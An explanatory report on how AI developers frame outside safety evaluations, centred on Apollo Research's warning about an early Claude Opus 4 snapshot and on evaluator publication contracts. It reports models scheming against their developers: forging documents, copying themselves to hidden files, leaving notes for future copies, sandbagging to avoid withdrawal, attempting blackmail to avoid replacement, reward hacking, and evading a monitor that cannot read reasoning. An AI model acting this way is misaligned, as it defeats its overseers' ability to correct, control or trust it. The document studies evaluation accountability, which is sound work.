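# How AI developers' framing affects the way outside safety evaluations are read

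## How outside test results reach the public

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour before release, and they let some outside organisations test them too. An outside organisation that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety claims is called a third-party evaluator. METR, a nonprofit, studies how far models can carry out AI research on their own, among other things. Apollo Research looks for scheming, which means a model covertly pursuing aims its developer or user did not intend. Governments also run evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The public often first sees these groups' findings in the developer's own report on the model, next to the developer's explanation of them.

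In a 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorted outside evaluations by purpose. An evaluator may confirm the developer's own tests by rerunning them or by checking whether they measure the right thing. A quiz on pathogens, for instance, may measure general knowledge of microbiology better than the ability to make a weapon. Evaluators may also apply their own methods, which can find problems the developer's would miss, or contribute expertise the developer lacks. An evaluator can sometimes confirm a developer's work by reviewing its methods without testing the model. Few groups outside the large companies could have repeated OpenAI's experiments on the worst-case misuse of gpt-oss, a model whose files anyone can download, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review how it had made its estimates, as it described in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external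 testing* (2025). OpenAI changed the procedure on their advice, then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

The AI Security Institute judges in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the science of evaluating AI is too young for outside tests to certify that a system is safe. Test results are evidence that somebody still has to interpret.

Much of that interpretation happens in system cards and risk reports. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model. It describes the developer's tests and their results, and includes outside findings. System cards help outsiders scrutinise a model, but the companies they describe keep control of them, as Samadi points out in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*. In a risk report, which is not tied to any one release, a developer argues how large the risk from its models is. Anthropic's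 policy requires a risk report to cover how harm could come about, the evidence on what the models can do, the safeguards and how well they work, and the risk that remains (Samadi, *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, 2026). Outside evaluators review these arguments too. METR had access to both the public report and a private version for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

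Before a release, evaluators often test a snapshot, a version of the model saved during training. They have to test early for their results to influence the release decision, but the developer may still be changing the model then, so the version they test can differ from the one customers get. TAIRC's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* describes a buyer who has a thick package of safety documents but cannot tell which version anyone tested.

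Organisations disagree about how much that difference matters. The Frontier Model Forum considers open-ended tests most valuable on versions that represent the released model, since a fault in an earlier version may be an artefact of development. Apollo Research argues that testing only the final version will not be enough to assess scheming, and wants outsiders to examine intermediate snapshots, the reward signals used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs. So the remark "this was an early snapshot" may be a good reason to discount a finding, but the evaluator may have specifically wanted evidence from early snapshots.

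### One finding, from contract to news story

Suppose an evaluator gives a model snapshot a simulated job keeping a company's accounts. The evaluator tells the model that the company will replace it if it makes one more mistake, and the model can edit the log of its errors. In 24 of 200 runs, it deletes entries from the log. This is an extreme scenario, an artificial test built to bring out behaviour that ordinary use would rarely provoke. The example is imaginary, but real findings go through the steps that follow.

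Before any text exists, the developer and the evaluator settle by contract who may later alter it. The evaluator may secure a publication right, which lets it publish its findings itself, and the developer may secure editorial control, which lets it approve, change or block what the evaluator publishes. OpenAI, for example, reviews and approves its assessors' publications. The developer also chooses its evaluator, and Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that experts see this as a threat to independence. Evaluators can decline work, and Apollo Research has a stated rule against accepting work that would end in a misrepresentation of its results.

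Next the developer decides what access to grant, including which snapshot the evaluator gets, for how long, with which safeguards switched on, and whether the evaluator can read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts). In the accounting example, an evaluator with the chain of thought might learn whether the model deleted the entries to hide its mistakes or because it took them for duplicates. Without it, the evaluator can report only that the entries disappeared. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave several organisations this kind of access. Anthropic has gone further with METR, giving a team there access close to an employee's, which makes METR an embedded evaluator. A developer can also refuse access altogether. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the two companies would not let the AI Security Institute test their new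 models. The developer's decisions limit what the evaluator can write, even though nobody edits the text at this stage.

The evaluator has the most freedom during the test. In open-ended work like this, it chooses the scenario, the number of runs and the rule for scoring them. It then writes in a draft, "In 24 of 200 runs, the snapshot deleted records of its own errors." Nobody else can change the text yet.

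Very few people know about an outside evaluator's finding before it is published. METR's rules in *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) limit information about an unreleased model, including which developer made it, to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames when they discuss it. This secrecy protects the developer's plans and makes access easier to grant. It also means that if a finding is never published, outsiders won't know that anything is missing.

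The draft then goes to the developer for review. The developer may ask for a redaction, the removal of specific details before publication, whether or not the report marks the cut. Some requests are clearly justified. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of the information behind its safety work could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. But a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk. In the accounting case, a reviewer at the developer might remove the name of the monitoring tool that failed to catch the deletions, for security, and correct a miscounted run, for accuracy. The same reviewer might also suggest replacing "deleted records of its own errors" with "removed log entries", which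 would neither protect a secret nor correct a mistake.

During the review, the developer's engineers may train the behaviour out of the model. The developer can then add that the released version no longer behaves this way. The evaluator can check that claim only if it gets access to the later version.

Who has final say over the published text depends on how the results are published. Reporters and editors then choose the headline and decide how much detail to keep. The developer and the evaluator can both brief a reporter, but neither can rewrite the story. A reporter who works from the system card alone on launch day has only the developer's account.

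### Four routes to print

The most direct way for a finding to reach the public is through a summary the developer writes in its own document. The evaluator may see the wording beforehand and object to it, but the developer decides what the summary says and whether the finding is relevant enough to include. OpenAI wrote in its answers to an international reporting framework for AI companies that it includes outside findings in system cards "where possible and relevant", and gave as examples Apollo's scheming tests and METR's autonomy tasks for its o1 model.

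A developer can instead include the evaluator's own words in its document, as a quoted passage or a signed appendix. The evaluator is then responsible for the wording, but the developer still decides how much to include, where to put it, and what to write around it. For example, the developer can quote one paragraph exactly and omit the next.

The evaluator can also publish a separate report after the developer has approved it. OpenAI says that METR's report on GPT-5, Apollo's on o1 and one on GPT-5 by Irregular, another outside assessor, were published this way after it checked them for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The evaluator chooses the title, order and emphasis, and readers can compare its account with the system card, but they cannot see anything the evaluator left out to win approval. Often the system card summarizes a finding and a separate report covers it more fully.

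Finally, the evaluator can publish a separate report that the developer has no right to approve. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the clearest example. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response. Under earlier arrangements, METR had needed approval for some reports as a whole.

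METR openly described how much influence the companies kept. Before approving the facts for release, any company could have withdrawn from the exercise without public notice. The companies could also redact non-public information, and METR flagged a redaction only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR itself softened the report by dropping some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement calls.

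A developer's right to redact evidence can matter a great deal even when the evaluator can state its conclusions freely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

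### The parts of developer framing

Developer framing means the developer's choices about which outside findings appear, where, in whose words and with which explanations. The table applies each of the six parts of framing to the accounting example, with one invented sentence written two ways.

| Part | What the developer chooses | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Which findings to include | "The model deleted error records in 24 runs and, when asked, denied it in 9 of them." | "The model deleted error records in 24 runs." |
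| Placement | Where the finding stands | Page 2, in the summary: "The evaluator saw the model delete error records." | Page 118, in an appendix: "The evaluator saw the model delete error records." |
| Attribution | Whose conclusion it appears to be | "The evaluator concluded that the model hides its mistakes." | "After outside testing, we concluded that the model hides its mistakes." |
| Wording | How strongly to describe the behaviour | "The model deleted records of its own errors in 24 of 200 runs." | "The model tidied its error log in a small minority of runs." |
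| Caveats | Which limits to state beside the finding | "The model deleted error records in 12% of runs." | "The model deleted error records in 12% of runs of an artificial scenario, and we have since retrained it." |
| Comparison | Which other models to set beside it | "The model deleted error records in 12% of runs, against 3% for our previous model." | "The model deleted error records in 12% of runs, against 19% for a competitor's model." |

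Every sentence in the table could be accurate, except perhaps for the word "tidied", so checking the facts would not settle which version serves readers better. The version with fewer caveats is not always more honest, because readers need to know some of the limits on what a finding shows. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works about AI evaluation, proposes that every published evaluation state who did the testing, its scope and method, what access and resources the testers had, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the result. A developer supplies part of this when it reports that a scenario was extreme, or how the model behaved both with and without its safeguards. Samadi warns that if a document emphasizes only the results with safeguards on, readers may credit the model with safety that comes partly from the system around it.

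A developer's framing can also make its model look riskier than the test results do. In one of Samadi's cases, the system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI rated the model's power to persuade as a "medium" risk under its own risk framework. The model counted as low risk in voice and only "marginally" crossed into medium in text. Samadi suggests that people may repeat the category more readily than the qualification, and a reader who remembered only the label would have been somewhat more worried than the measurements warranted.

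Whether each of these six parts changes what readers believe is a separate question from whether it leaves them better or worse informed, because readers can change their minds for good reasons. Spin is reporting that makes a result look more favourable than the data warrant, so a caveat that calms readers is spin only if the data gave cause for alarm. With the accounting model, that depends on whether the retraining worked, which readers of the system card cannot find out unless somebody tested the later version and published the result.

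## The Claude Opus 4 case: a warning, a bug and extreme scenarios

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card of more than 120 pages. On pages 30 and 31, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) quotes Apollo Research's advice against deploying an early snapshot of the model, then gives the company's reasons for thinking the released version behaved better. Apollo tested the released version a few weeks later and published the results, so readers can compare Anthropic's explanations with outside evidence.

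### What Apollo tested and what it advised

Anthropic hired Apollo to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment. Apollo mostly used its existing tests for in-context scheming, where a model works out from its situation that scheming would serve its goal. The goal comes from a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. In one test, the model works through a simulated company's files and discovers that the company is about to replace it with a model that has a different goal. The tested model can interfere, and Apollo records whether it does.

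Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) explains the set-up. A prompt with a "strong goal nudge" gives the model a goal, such as spreading renewable energy, and adds that nothing else matters, while a prompt with "no nudge" only states the goal. One task, which tests for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), also has a version with no goal.

Anthropic printed Apollo's summary as eight bullet points. Apollo had seen more strategic deception from the snapshot than from any other frontier model it had studied. When the snapshot schemed, it was more proactive than earlier models, and it sometimes kept up the deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions. It tried to write self-propagating worms, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. More reassuringly, it was worse than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging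 other AI models, and Apollo did not think it capable enough to cause a catastrophe while scheming. But Apollo wrote that it schemed and deceived "at such high rates that we advise against deploying this model", whether inside the company or to the public.

All of this is Apollo's wording, with one visible change. The phrase "the early Claude Opus 4 snapshot" appears seven times in square brackets, evidently replacing another name. The substitution is accurate, and Apollo kept it when it later quoted its own advice. But readers also see the snapshot caveat seven times before they reach Anthropic's response.

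In that response, Anthropic wrote that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had seen in the snapshot, and it called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, "highly concerning". It also qualified the findings. The passage contains four caveats in all, including one from Apollo itself.

| Caveat | Whose words | Place in the May card |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo tested an early snapshot | Anthropic's, before and after the quotation, plus the bracketed phrases inside it | Pages 30 and 31 |
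| A training fault, since fixed, largely explains the findings | Anthropic's | Page 31, just after Apollo's advice, with details on page 37 |
| The scenarios were extreme and artificial | Anthropic's | Page 31 |
| The deception would probably not have worked | Apollo's | Page 30, in the fifth of its eight points |

Apollo's advice does not appear in the summary that opens the card's chapter on alignment (pages 22 to 25). Anthropic reported there that none of the snapshots it tested showed significant signs of systematic deception or sandbagging. Apollo had found a snapshot that deceived more than any model before it and that could sandbag to keep its developer from withdrawing it. The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because the tests were different. Anthropic was looking for hidden goals that a model pursues consistently, and it checked for sandbagging mainly by reading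 the model's reasoning during tests of dangerous abilities. Apollo had built a situation in which doing well would get the model withdrawn. Still, someone who read only this summary would not have known that an outside group had given such a stark warning. Anthropic also left Apollo out of the shorter public summary in its *Transparency Hub* (2025), which described the problems of early versions as "largely resolved".

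### How far each caveat goes

The snapshot caveat matters because Apollo's advice concerned an earlier version than the one Anthropic released, so nobody could assume that Apollo's rates applied to the released model. But the caveat alone gives no reason to think the released version was better. Later training could have reduced the scheming, left it unchanged or made it worse, and only running the same tests on both versions could show which.

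The training fault is the most important caveat because it is the only one that implies the problem has gone. Anthropic's explanation has two steps, and a summary that says only that Anthropic forgot a dataset and put it back omits the qualification attached to each. Anthropic first attributed Apollo's findings "largely but not entirely" to the snapshot's severe tendency to obey harmful system prompts. Six pages later, it disclosed that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts (fine-tuning is the later training that shapes how a model behaves). Anthropic did not think this omission was the only cause of the obedience, and it needed several different changes to training to fix the problem.

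Anthropic had good evidence that the model had become less obedient to harmful instructions. In one evaluation, a system prompt told the model to help sell sham medical products through a medical advice app. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model complied at the much lower rate of earlier Claude models. This evidence doesn't show whether the obedience had caused the scheming. Apollo's published example prompts set harmless goals such as renewable energy, and the harm came from how the model pursued them. Anthropic could have tested the link by retraining the snapshot with the dataset restored and nothing else changed, then asking Apollo to repeat its tests.

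Anthropic pointed out that most of Apollo's prompts asked the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and that none resembled an ordinary request for a helpful and harmless assistant. Company names like "SocialMedia Co." also made the settings look fake. These are good reasons not to use Apollo's rates to predict how often customers would encounter deception. But the artificial scenarios don't explain why the snapshot did so much worse than earlier models in the same kind of setting, so Anthropic still found the increase concerning.

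Anthropic's description of the scenarios also left out that the snapshot schemed at least some of the time in almost all the tests even without the nudge. Apollo Research later gave this result as one of its three main reasons for the advice. Anthropic's "most" is consistent with those runs, but a reader of the card could not tell what had happened in them.

Extreme scenarios also make words such as "rare" hard to interpret. In its summary, Anthropic called the released model's most extreme acts of self-preservation rare and difficult to elicit. Yet in one of its scenarios, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair was about to replace it, and it attempted blackmail in 84% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left the model no option except blackmail or accepting its replacement. The summary and the 84% figure can both be right, because few situations resemble that one. Anthropic's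 *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, reprinted the summary and added a note that in some simulated scenarios models take extreme actions "tens of percent of the time".

Apollo itself doubted that the deception would have worked, though a reader could easily mistake this for reassurance from Anthropic. Apollo later published the most extreme transcript. The snapshot forged a "legally binding" commitment to animal welfare with invented signatures, drafted a press release about it, copied itself to hidden files and wrote scripts to keep restoring its preferred settings. Apollo judged that the plan would probably have failed even in the toy setting, partly because the model had set up a scheduled task incorrectly.

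So the snapshot was not very good at scheming, but this is not evidence that it was any less inclined to scheme. A later model with the same inclination that made fewer mistakes would be more dangerous. Anthropic did have its own evidence that the released model lacked the competence to scheme well. When it told Opus 4 to secretly carry out a harmful task alongside an ordinary one, the model never succeeded under a monitor that could read its reasoning, but it succeeded in 19% of attempts when the monitor could not.

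### What Anthropic offered in place of a retest

Anthropic said it had no results from Apollo's tests for the final model. It believed the model's behaviour in such scenarios was "now roughly in line with other deployed models", and it based this mainly on an automated audit.

In the audit, AI agents built on Claude played the part of a human evaluator and held 414 conversations with the final model, working from 207 instructions that Anthropic's staff had compiled. An agent could write system prompts, invent tools for the model, and rewind a conversation to try another approach. Some instructions set up chances for the model to escape its safeguards, "in a similar spirit" to Apollo's tests. Claude Sonnet 3.7 then scored each conversation on ten scales, including deception and self-preservation. The audit covered far more kinds of behaviour than Apollo's tests, and the agents could change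 tactics when the model refused.

But Anthropic chose the scenarios, ran the audit and used its own models as both auditor and judge. Anthropic disclosed in October that Apollo had not shared the full details of its tests with the company, which limited how closely the audit could reproduce them. Anthropic had also trained the model on a few dozen prompts made with the audit tool, which might have taught it to pass the audit without improving its behaviour elsewhere. The company thought the number too small to matter and had seen no appreciable change even in the behaviours those prompts targeted. That defence is reasonable, but readers again had to rely on Anthropic's own account.

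Apollo retested the released model and, with Anthropic's permission, published the comparison on 19 June 2025, about four weeks after the release. Without the strong nudge, the released model schemed about half as often as the snapshot, a statistically significant drop, but still more often than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. With the nudge, the overall rate did not change significantly. The model improved on four of the seven tasks and got worse on the other three.

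Anthropic was therefore right that the model had improved. Its claim that the model was in line with others seems less accurate when the comparison is with Anthropic's own Sonnet models. The claim may be more accurate for other companies' models, since Apollo noted that it had given its advice before testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The results also fit poorly with the explanation based on obedience. If the snapshot schemed mainly because it took its instructions too seriously, the fix should have helped most where the instructions were strongest, but it made no clear difference there. This doesn't refute Anthropic's explanation, because the fix targeted prompts that asked for harm, and Apollo warned that results with the strong nudge are hard to interpret because they reflect both a model's ability to scheme and its inclination to do so. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which of the changes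 to training produced the improvement.

Apollo also reconsidered its advice. It was still uncertain whether the recommendation had been right or overly cautious, partly because it had not known how Anthropic trained the model or which safeguards would surround it. It called the recommendation a soft one and published wording it would have preferred, which recommended that Anthropic investigate the source of the scheming and do more safety training before deployment. Anthropic reported that it had done more such training. The new wording was harsher in one respect, because it added that everyday users would probably encounter some forms of deception. Apollo made the change because people had sometimes misunderstood the original, even though Anthropic had quoted it in full.

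### What a clean retest would have been worth

An example with invented numbers shows the value of a retest. Suppose a reader of the May card thinks it 80% likely that the bug, now fixed, explains the whole of Apollo's finding, and 20% likely that a problem remains in the released model. Apollo then repeats its tests on that model and finds nothing. The tests would catch a remaining problem 70% of the time and never raise a false alarm.

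Imagine 1,000 situations like this one. In 800 of them the bug explains everything, and the retest finds nothing. In the other 200 a problem remains, and the retest catches it in 140 and misses it in 60. That makes 860 clean retests, of which 60 hide a problem, so the reader's doubt falls to about 7%:

(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.06 / 0.86 ≈ 0.07

Without a retest, the reader has only the developer's statement that the model now behaves like others. Suppose the developer would always make that statement if the bug explained everything, and would make it 90% of the time if a problem remained, because its own audit would usually miss the problem. A reader who initially saw a 20% chance that a problem remained would then lower that estimate only to about 18%, even if the developer was completely sincere.

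An in-house audit that caught and reported problems as reliably as Apollo's tests would reduce the doubt to the same 7%, but readers can't easily judge how reliable the audit is. Outside tests have a similar weakness. If the released model could often recognise a test and behave well during it, the retest might catch a remaining problem only 30% of the time, and a clean result would leave the doubt at about 15%. Apollo found explicit signs of such recognition in under 1% of cases, but it expected the most capable models to increasingly notice tests.

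The real retest still found some scheming, which counts against the idea that the bug explained the whole finding. That idea is more optimistic than Anthropic's own "largely but not entirely".

### The later version of the card

Anthropic revised the card on 16 July and again on 2 September 2025, both times after Apollo had published its retest. The changelog in the later version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) lists an added footnote, formatting corrections and new figures for a coding test. Anthropic did not change the wording of the Apollo passage or the paragraph about the missing dataset. The passage still states that Anthropic has no results from these tests for the final model, and it doesn't mention Apollo's published results. In October, Anthropic linked to Apollo's post in its risk report and gave METR, which was reviewing that report, a private, more detailed version of Apollo's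 findings, but a buyer or journalist who read only the system card would not have learned about either.

### Candid about the warning, alone on the fix

On the favourable reading, Anthropic published a damaging recommendation that it could have left out, volunteered its mistake with the dataset and admitted that it had no final results. Other developers were disclosing less at the time. Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had been criticised for late or missing model cards.

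One criticism is that readers had only Anthropic's account of the fix when the model came out, when most people were probably forming their opinions of it. A commenter on *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it a strange choice to hire Apollo, receive such advice and then not hire it again for the final model. The same commenter liked the card overall and thought that companies which neither admit the risks nor take reasonable precautions were far worse. Neither Anthropic nor Apollo explained publicly why there was no retest before release. Apollo may not have had time, or it may have declined to give a formal assessment, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

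The favourable reading is stronger on what Anthropic chose to include, since a company that prints the harshest sentence in full and agrees with much of it is hard to accuse of spin. On the fix, the critical reading is stronger. Anthropic's reassurance depended mostly on the retraining having worked, and readers could not check that, though they could judge for themselves how much an early snapshot or a fake company name should count. Apollo's retest later showed that the retraining had worked only in part.

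## The case for publishing outside findings in the developer's own report

One argument for publishing an outside finding in the developer's own report is that the developer can explain it best. A developer knows which version an evaluator tested and what changed afterwards. It can also disclose its own confidential information when it chooses, while an evaluator that has signed a confidentiality agreement has to ask first. For example, Apollo could report what the Claude Opus 4 snapshot did, but only Anthropic could tell readers about the missing dataset.

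OpenAI has set out this position in the most detail. It is open to evaluators publishing their findings, but wants to approve what they publish. In a survey of developers by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, OpenAI said that it has the "final say" over what goes into system cards and shows evaluators any summary it plans to publish.

### What the developer can add

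Outside evaluators work quickly and can make mistakes. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access any evaluator had before it released o3 was between two and three weeks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists problems that tend to surface when one group repeats another's tests, such as coding errors, biased scoring, and settings that change the result. The developer's engineers may spot these problems in a draft because they know how the model should behave with a given tool.

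The developer can also confirm that a result is sound. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that METR gave OpenAI during its tests of GPT-5. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

Some details could help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on biological safety tests proposes three levels of disclosure. Evaluators would normally publish a study's research question, general methods, main findings and limitations. They would share detailed threat models and in-depth methods only with trusted experts, and specific weaknesses in a model only with the parties who need to know. A weakness could be disclosed more widely once the developer had fixed it, or after a preset period such as 12 months.

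This is a strong argument for withholding detailed methods but a weaker one for withholding conclusions. A finding such as "The model deleted records of its own errors" gives an attacker very little help. The Forum itself recommends publishing the main findings, with exceptions for those that would reveal a new threat or a weakness that attackers could still exploit.

Publishing findings could also reveal commercially sensitive information to competitors. Anthropic gives details about computing power and training as examples of such information. But a reader may need to know about the training to judge a fix, and a developer can decide that a particular secret is worth disclosing, as Anthropic did with the missing dataset.

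The argument from context is that a single test result is easy to misread. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) has good examples. In one, METR estimated GPT-5.4's "time horizon", which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a person would need. The estimate was at first about 13 hours. METR's staff then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, where a model exploits a shortcut in the test instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

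Context can also make a model look more dangerous. The AI Security Institute raised the limit on how much text models could use in simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit, so the score was a minimum. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when good scores might get it retrained or withheld. It still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, so the correct answers alone would have reassured readers too much.

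OpenAI therefore recommends that evaluation reports state:

- the claim that the test was meant to support, and what the tasks involved;
- the exact system tested, including its tools and safeguards;
- how much time, money and text the model could use, and how many attempts it had;
- how the evaluators tried to draw out the behaviour;
- how they checked for distortions such as reward hacking, refusals, and answers that the model had already seen in training.

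This list is sensible, and it covers much more than most one-paragraph summaries in system cards could hold. OpenAI makes the details "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", so a developer could still cite those concerns to withhold any of them. The guidance also doesn't specify how outsiders should test for misalignment or a model's inclination to behave badly. Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4 was a finding of that kind, so the guidance offers little help in the cases where people are most likely to dispute a developer's explanation.

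Developers that make safety cases have another reason to put everything in one document. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI defines a safety case as a structured argument that the company manages an activity's risks adequately, including its assumptions, its uncertainties and the risk that remains. An outside finding is one piece of evidence in such an argument. If it appears only in a separate report, readers have to work out for themselves which of the developer's claims it supports or weakens.

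That advantage depends on the developer including the findings that hurt its case. The Frontier Model Forum warns reviewers of safety arguments to watch for developers that use supportive data selectively and dismiss contradictory findings. Outside evaluators can also supply the context themselves. METR and Apollo found the complications in the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 examples, though Apollo needed access to the model's reasoning to do so.

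The Forum's report describes what its members do or are considering, and their approaches differ. It treats outside assessment as a complement to internal work, never a replacement. It says assessors should receive only the information they need, sign confidentiality agreements and protect what they learn. The Forum set no rule on who should publish the findings. In August 2025 it said protocols were still needed for sharing findings while protecting commercial information.

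### What an evaluator may publish under OpenAI's contracts

In November 2025, OpenAI published three excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. The excerpts use different names for the parties, so they may come from different agreements, and a given evaluator may not have signed all of them.

The publication clause lets an evaluator use its results for research, academic publication and education, on three conditions. The use must be non-commercial, which presumably bars a testing firm from selling a report on its results, though the excerpt does not define the term. The evaluator must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without written permission. OpenAI must also approve the text in writing before publication, even if it contains nothing confidential.

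The definition of confidential information includes OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs, and anything the evaluator created or discovered by using them. An evaluator's own finding about an unreleased model therefore counts as OpenAI's confidential information. Snapshots count as models here, and the test is whether OpenAI has released that particular version by the planned publication date. A snapshot that is never released stays confidential even after its successor goes on sale. If Apollo had tested the Claude Opus 4 snapshot under these terms, it would still have needed permission to publish the results after the launch.

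A separate confidentiality clause covers nearly everything the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business and technology, all the work it produces under the contract, and the contract's terms. The clause exempts information that is already public, that the evaluator already had, or that it lawfully got from someone else. So an evaluator can describe a test it had already invented, but may need permission to disclose the terms it agreed to.

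Under the last excerpt, confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. The excerpt also exempts some information in non-commercial research papers from the start, if OpenAI has approved it in writing or it comes from a version OpenAI has released to the public. Evaluators may also disclose what a law or court order requires, as long as they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

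Suppose OpenAI had made the model in the accounting example. OpenAI gives the evaluator an early snapshot on 1 March and the final version on 20 March, then releases it on 1 April. The table shows what the evaluator could publish, on the most natural reading of the excerpts.

| What the evaluator has | 31 March, the day before release | 2 April, the day after release | Two years after release |
|---|---|---|---|
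| Results from the early snapshot | Nothing without OpenAI's written approval | Nothing without approval, because OpenAI never released the snapshot | No longer confidential under the expiry clause, unless they are a trade secret |
| Results from its tests of the final version in March | Nothing without approval | Still needs approval under the publication clause; exempt from confidentiality under the expiry clause if the paper is non-commercial | No longer confidential under the expiry clause, unless they are a trade secret |
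| New tests on the public model, run outside the contract | None exist yet | Free to publish | Free to publish |

On the day after release, the two clauses conflict over tests of the final version. OpenAI seems to take the stricter view. It told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators may publish freely if they test the deployed model independently, but that results from before release need its approval.

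Repeating the tests on the public model is therefore the safest way to publish without permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 among the models METR has tested without company involvement. But an evaluator that repeats its tests as an ordinary customer may lose access to the model's full reasoning or to a version with fewer safeguards. In the accounting example, it could report how often the released model deletes error records, but it could not reveal that the snapshot had done so in 24 of 200 runs, so readers could not tell whether the retraining had helped.

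The two-year limit also helps evaluators less than it appears to. An evaluator who is also bound by the publication clause might still need approval after two years, because that clause has no end date and the expiry clause grants no new right to use the work. Even if the evaluator were free to publish, few people might care by then. METR tested GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol the following June, so a finding held for two years would probably describe a model that most customers had stopped using.

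### Approval as a power to delay or refuse

The main objection is that the publication clause does not limit OpenAI to the two reasons it gives for review, which are confidentiality and factual accuracy. The power to withhold approval until an evaluator corrects an error also lets OpenAI withhold it until after the launch, or permanently. OpenAI can also present a dispute over wording as one over accuracy. In the accounting example, a reviewer might insist that "deleted records of its own errors" is inaccurate because nobody has proved that the model knew they were errors.

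The excerpts contain no deadline for OpenAI's answer, no list of acceptable reasons for refusal and no way to appeal. They also don't require a published report to mark what OpenAI removed. OpenAI calls the excerpts "illustrative", so the full contracts may contain protections the public hasn't seen. The published terms limit OpenAI's power mainly through the exemption for released versions and the two-year expiry. OpenAI also says it never makes payment depend on the results, which removes one form of pressure but doesn't limit its approval power.

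OpenAI can answer that it has used this power with restraint. METR, Apollo and Irregular have all published reports after its review. Sato, who worked on METR's report on GPT-5, said the cuts had not changed the report's conclusions or tone. Sato also considered the review reasonable for a public report not meant as formal oversight. This is good evidence that the review did little harm in that case. But we can't tell from it how often OpenAI refuses or delays a report, because an evaluator might not be free to mention one that OpenAI had blocked.

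In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. Lawyers can judge what is confidential, but it is less clear why checking for secrets or factual errors should require approval from communications staff.

Practice in computer security partly supports delaying publication. People who find a flaw in software commonly give the maker time to fix it before they publish, and OpenAI asks those who report flaws in its own systems to keep quiet while it works on a fix. But when OpenAI finds a flaw in somebody else's software, it reserves the right to disclose it without the maker's consent in certain circumstances. Under the published excerpts, evaluators have no such right over findings about OpenAI's unreleased models. Unlike many people who find software flaws, evaluators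 have accepted private access on agreed terms. Still, a fixed waiting period would give OpenAI time to address a problem without letting it delay publication indefinitely.

A developer needs some power to block publication in order to protect secrets, but not to correct errors or supply context, because it can send corrections to the evaluator and print its own explanation beside the finding. It could also put an outside report in its system card and give up the power to edit it. The Future of Life Institute's survey let companies say that they had committed in advance to reprint an independent report without redactions. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, selected this option among several arrangements, though it would not name its evaluators. OpenAI did not select it, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's November 2026 agreement with Apollo, which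 rules out redactions requested simply because a finding is unfavourable.

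## The case for evaluators publishing under their own name

If a developer can explain an outside finding without controlling its text, the evaluator can publish the finding and let the developer respond in public. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, on the usual practice, in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Even when outsiders run the tests, the developer still decides how to describe the results if they appear only in its own report.

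When an evaluator signs its own report, readers know whose judgement they are reading. A phrase such as "After outside testing, we concluded" leaves them unsure whether the evaluator agreed. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

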